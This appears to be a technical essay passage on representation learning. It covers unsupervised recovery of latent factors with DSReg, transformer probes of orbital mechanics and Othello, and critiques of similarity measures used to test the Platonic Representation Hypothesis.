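Without labels, nobody can treat a single output as a physical quantity. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup left without moving a nearby knife. If one output mixes the two positions, changing it moves both objects. A cost function that applies only to the knife changes under rotation, so the planning guarantee doesn't cover it.

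The table compares the degrees of identification.

| Data or assumption | What stays unknown | Distances preserved? | Linear readout of each factor? | One output per factor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single images | Any remixing that keeps the distribution | No | No | No |
| d + 1 varied environments | Order and each factor's scale, which may be nonlinear | No | No | Yes |
| LeJEPA with Gaussian factors | A rotation or reflection | Yes | Yes | No |
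| The same, with distinct effects on the image | Order and signs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some tasks don't require recovering every hidden factor separately. In *From Generalist to Specialist Representation*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2026) aim only to separate the factors that matter for a task from those that don't. For example, a self-driving car needs the positions of other cars but not their colors, and it may not matter if the representation mixes those positions together.

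### Finding individual factors with DSReg

DSReg is a method for removing the rotation without labels. It uses the set of pixels each factor affects, which Zheng, Klindt and colleagues call the factor's footprint. The factors' distribution can't be used to find the rotation, because rotating Gaussian factors leaves that distribution unchanged.

In a five-pixel image, suppose the cup affects pixels 1 to 3 and the knife affects pixels 4 and 5, for a total of five effects. After a 45-degree rotation of the factors, each new factor moves both objects and so affects all five pixels, for a total of ten. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest effects. This can work even when the objects affect some of the same pixels. If a lamp affects all five pixels and a cup affects three, the correct factors have eight effects and the rotated ones still have ten. But if two factors affect exactly the same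 pixels, the rotation doesn't change the total.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest effects recovers every factor, apart from order and signs, under two conditions beyond those of LeJEPA. No two factors may have the same footprint, and no fixed combination of the factors that affect a pixel may leave that pixel unchanged in every state. Only one rotated version of a model can satisfy both conditions, again apart from order and signs. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because they allow any decoder.

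The first condition is demanding for images, because a pixel belongs to a factor's footprint if the factor affects it in at least one possible state. If a cup and a knife can each appear anywhere in the image, both footprints are the whole image, and the theorem doesn't apply.

The proof covers the count of effects, but in practice DSReg uses their total size. It estimates how the pixels change with the encoder's outputs near many sample states, then picks the rotation that minimizes the sum of the sizes of these changes. This doesn't require retraining the encoder. It might still separate the cup from the knife, because in any one state they affect different pixels, but the two measures can in principle favor different rotations.

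In simulations where every factor had a different footprint, DSReg recovered the individual factors almost perfectly, while LeJEPA's outputs stayed mixed. Zheng and colleagues also trained encoders on rendered images of objects, where DSReg matched the rotation they found using the true labels. Three standard methods that used only the outputs did hardly better than no rotation.

On dSprites, another set of rendered shapes, LeJEPA only partly recovered the factors to begin with. DSReg still beat two kinds of variational autoencoder there, but it can't restore information that the encoder has lost. DSReg also helped in six practical tests, including editing images and controlling simulated objects.

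As the theory predicts, DSReg failed to separate two factors with identical footprints, though it did separate the pair from all the other factors. The color and brightness of a fixed object could be such a pair, since both affect the same pixels. Zheng and colleagues suggest using changes over time or simple interventions to tell such factors apart. They have not yet tested DSReg on a physical robot.

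## Separately trained networks and the orbit experiment

Theorems about images state which factors a network recovers if its training succeeds and the world meets certain conditions. We can also train a network on a simulated world whose hidden variables we know, then look for those variables in what it learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

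The training data came from ten million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, with every body's position recorded at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its mean squared error when predicting one step ahead in new systems was about 1/6,000 of the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is.

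Newton's laws give the same predictions from the bodies' masses, relative positions and velocities, which make up the system's state. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network had learned to use that state.

### The probe and the five force laws

A few examples can fit many rules, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to favor some of them. To measure this bias, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets in which the output was a simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared the copies' outputs for new orbits. If the network works from the Newtonian state, most copies should give similar outputs for moments with similar states. A comparison model that received the true state behaved this way, but the network did not.

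They then trained the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r². A program searched for a short formula that reproduced the network's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Force law implied by the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
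| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

When the predictions came from a model given the true state, the program found Newton's law in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network uses different rules for different data instead of one law.

There are probably fewer rules than formulas. If the predictions follow no simple formula, the search returns whichever one happens to fit the sample. No planet in the simulation has a mass above 0.001 Suns, so in those units either the second or the fifth formula is practically constant, depending on whether m₁ or m₂ is the planet's mass. The table is good evidence that the predictions were poor, but not that the network contains five theories of gravity.

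### What the positions leave out

A planet's acceleration depends on the star's mass and the planet's distance from the star, but not on the planet's own mass. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another. The orbits therefore contain no information about the planets' masses, which varied by a factor of 10,000. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, so no network could calculate the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues supplied the force at two points of each test orbit during the further training, which is enough in principle to determine the missing factor. But the network had to retain those values, while the comparison model received the masses directly.

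Another of their tests avoids the problem by scaling the forces so that each planet's largest force is 1, which removes the masses and leaves a quantity that depends only on positions. They gave the network these scaled forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of the Sun's eight planets, and its predictions were still poor.

They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. These orbits do determine the masses, because the bodies' distances from their common center give the ratio, and the size and period of the orbit give the total. The probe failed again, and the implied force was proportional to m₁e^(−r). But the bodies were very light. A pair with a combined mass of 0.01 Suns, 20 times as far apart as the Earth and the Sun, takes about 900 years to orbit once, so a series of weekly positions reveals little about the masses.

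The test on the Sun's planets is therefore the best evidence that the network doesn't readily apply Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that the network lacks the information. Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the rest. The answers were mostly poor, although such models can state Newton's law when asked.

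In another example, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello and then probed them for the state of the board. A transformer trained on games scored no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike (0.70 against 0.71), and it scored worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). But when both were then taught to report which color had more pieces, the one trained on games was right 96% of the time and the other only 75%. Training on games had clearly taught it something about the board that the probe didn't detect. Still, across five kinds of network, higher probe scores went with better learning of such tasks.

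The networks also tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, its reconstruction often had some pieces wrong but still allowed the correct moves. Predicting the next legal move doesn't require distinguishing such boards, although the difference may matter later in the game.

### Kepler's variables and Newton's

Predicting a planet's position doesn't require a force. Kepler described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them, and an ellipse with the right timing gives every future position. If a is half the ellipse's longest diameter, T the period and r the current distance from the star, then

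$$\text{acceleration}=\frac{4\pi^2a^3}{T^2r^2}.$$

So the ellipse determines the acceleration, and the planet's position and velocity, together with the star's mass, determine the ellipse. Because each description can be computed from the other, even perfect data on these orbits can't distinguish between them. Data on heavier planets could, because the planets' pull on one another would bend their orbits away from ellipses.

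In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found both descriptions in trained networks. They simulated single planets and trained networks to predict the next coordinates. When a network was given only the last two positions, a linear readout of its activations recovered the force with an R² of 0.999 and the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. When it was given 100 positions, the R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The longer history also gave better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise.

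Both cases used the same data, so the amount of history available to the network determined which variables were easiest to read. But the force was easier to recover here than in the original experiment because every planet orbited a star of the same mass, which makes the acceleration a fixed function of position. If the star's mass is unknown, two positions aren't enough to predict the third.

Liu and colleagues also blame the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Their network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 labels, with nothing to indicate which labels were neighbors. After training, a linear readout of the labels' internal vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86.

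Rounding also hides the force. The labels are 0.0143 astronomical units apart (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). If we predict the Earth's position from its previous two weekly positions, assuming it moves in a straight line at constant speed, we are off by about 0.0145 units, roughly one label. For Jupiter, the error is 27 times smaller. For most planets in the weekly data, three successive positions therefore reveal almost nothing about the force. A network has to combine many positions, which favors fitting a curve.

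### How to compare two networks

Other experiments suggest that networks become more alike as they improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". On this view, pictures and text are projections of the same world, and more capable networks come closer to representing it.

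The internal numbers of two networks have no common axes, so researchers compare how each network relates the same items to one another. For example, we can show 1,024 pictures to a vision network and give their captions to a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbors in each network. The average share of neighbors that appear on both lists is the mutual nearest-neighbor score, which is about 1% for unrelated networks. Another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of items.

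*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can get higher scores on such measures without being more alike. If two networks each assigned 1,024 random numbers to every item, their linear CKA would be about 0.5. Depth also inflates the scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

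Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which caption belongs to which picture and repeating the whole analysis, including the choice of layers. If only 5% of shuffles score above τ, a raw score s becomes

$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive to short distances showed no agreement after the correction. They therefore propose that networks converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them. They found the same pattern with videos. A correlation of 0.45 is still consistent with some convergence in the overall arrangement.

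*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once, because the nearest-neighbor score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore uses a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the items into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counts the links that two networks share. This overlap also rose with ability after the correction.

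The tree depends heavily on local structure, because it always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbor, and those links make up at least half of it. The rising overlap may therefore come largely from the local agreement that Gröger and colleagues had already found.

You et al. then gave shared links less credit when the two networks disagreed about their length. The stricter they were, the weaker the trend became, both locally and globally. But their standards were severe, since in the middle setting a 10% difference in length removes more than 99.99% of the credit. Networks could therefore agree fairly well on distances and still get almost no credit.

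### Nearly equal predictions, unlike representations

The conditions for guaranteed translation between two agents include exact agreement on predictions, which separately trained networks never reach. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study what happens when predictions are only close. They consider networks whose last step has the form

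$$p(y|x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}},$$

where f(x) is the network's vector for the input and g(y) its vector for a label. Most language models and image classifiers have this form. If two such networks give every label exactly the same probability for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, each network's input vectors are a linear transformation of the other's.

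Two networks can make nearly the same predictions even when their image vectors are far from being linear transformations of each other. In a constructed example, the labels' vectors are points around a circle, and each image's vector is close to its own label's. A second network has the same labels in a different order. If the vectors are long, both networks give almost all the probability to the right label, so the order affects only the tiny probabilities of wrong labels. Increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the relative entropy between the predictions from 0.89 to 0.0001. The linear similarity of the image vectors stayed around 0.001, on a scale where 1 means that one set is a linear transformation of the other.

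Nielsen and colleagues saw similar reordering in networks trained on small photographs. One network placed trucks between cars and ships, and another placed them between cars and horses. Their losses on new images were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their similarity was only 0.55. The relative entropy between their predictions was about 1.1, so the networks made different errors that resulted in about the same loss.

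A distance that takes small probabilities seriously gives a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the networks' logits, which are the logarithms of the probabilities shifted to average zero. If one network gives an unlikely label probability 0.001 and another gives it 0.000001, the relative entropy may be only 0.001, but the logarithms differ by 6.9. Let d be the root-mean-square distance between the two networks' logits, m the number of dimensions in f, and μ the variance of the logits in the least variable of the m directions that f can produce. Then

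$$\text{similarity}\ge1-\frac{d^2}{m\mu}.$$

Relative entropy also bounds d if every probability is at least some fixed positive number, but this bound is nearly useless for language models. With 50,000 possible tokens, the smallest probability is at most 1/50,000, so d² can be as large as 23 million times the relative entropy.

The 2026 paper also tests this by training student networks to imitate a teacher network. On an artificial task, students that minimized relative entropy matched the teacher's accuracy of 0.999 but had a similarity of only 0.58. Students that matched the logits had the same accuracy and a similarity of 0.999. On pictures of birds, a linear readout could identify features such as crest color from the teacher and, less accurately, from students that matched its logits. The readout did barely better than chance on students that minimized relative entropy.

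The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance, because on both tasks the students that matched logits also ended closer to the teacher in relative entropy.

Larger networks may show less of this variety. In the 2025 paper's experiments on artificial data, wider networks were more similar in their predictions and representations.

### Similar representations, different variables

High similarity doesn't show that two networks use the same variables. Suppose one network has separate outputs for the position of a cup and the brightness of a lamp, and a second network has the same two outputs rotated by 45 degrees, so that each of its outputs mixes the two factors. The nearest-neighbor score, the tree overlap and linear CKA are still all exactly 1.

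Low scores can be misleading too. If we multiply the first network's output for the cup by 100, photographs with similar cup positions become neighbors almost regardless of the lamp. The neighbor lists change, although the network contains the same information as before.

Two networks can also agree because both rely on the same accidental correlation in their data. If boats always appear on water in the training pictures, both networks may group boats by the water around them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this kind of objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations and doesn't establish a single underlying reality. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes there is no consensus on what networks converge to.

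### Evidence, shared data or architecture

Networks might agree because the evidence allows only one solution, because they learned from the same data with the same accidental patterns, or because their design favors the same solution. The design can include a preference for simplicity. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) describes the hypothesis that gradient descent, the usual training method, tends to find structurally simple representations that generalize well. Comparing existing models, as Gröger and colleagues did, can't separate these explanations because the models differ in size, data and design at once.

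Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, controlled some of these differences. They trained networks of the same design to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, but varied the fixed encoder that processed the images. Three encoder families were transformers, and the other encoder was a ResNet, an older convolutional design. They compared each prediction network with a reference network that used a transformer encoder.

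Early in training, the prediction networks were usually less alike than their encoders. Those with transformer encoders then often became more similar to the reference, so their similarity didn't come only from the encoders. The network with the ResNet encoder stayed the least similar.

It was also worse at most tasks, succeeding in 26% of attempts to push an object into place, against 90% for the reference network. But poor learning alone doesn't seem to explain its low similarity, because it was still the least similar on a maze task where it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more than three of the networks with transformer encoders. This suggests that the encoder was responsible, though not necessarily its architecture, since the encoders also differed in how they had been trained. And because all the prediction networks shared the same design and training data, the convergence among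 the others doesn't show that the environment forced them to converge.

To separate the explanations, we must change one at a time. To test for shared accidents, we could train networks of the same design on separate sets of photographs and add a small mark to every picture of a boat in one set, both sets or neither. If the networks are more alike when both sets have the mark than when neither does, some of their agreement comes from accidents in the data. To isolate the effect of architecture, we could train a ResNet and a transformer on the same pictures with the same objective.

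The effect of evidence is easiest to test in a world where we know what the data can determine. Klindt and colleagues emphasize that identifiability depends on both the world and the learning objective. Single photographs of the cup and the lamp don't determine the axes of Gaussian factors, so if networks trained on separate photographs still learned the same axes, the agreement would have to come from their design. Adding photographs from suitably different rooms would make the factors identifiable, and then even networks with very different designs should agree.

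Orbits allow a similar test. Liu and colleagues' networks could describe the motion with either ellipses or forces, and which was easier to read from a network depended on the length of history it was given. If the planets were heavy enough to disturb one another, ellipses would no longer fit, and the positions would contain information about their masses. We could then train networks of several designs, with different lengths of history, and check whether they all encode those masses.
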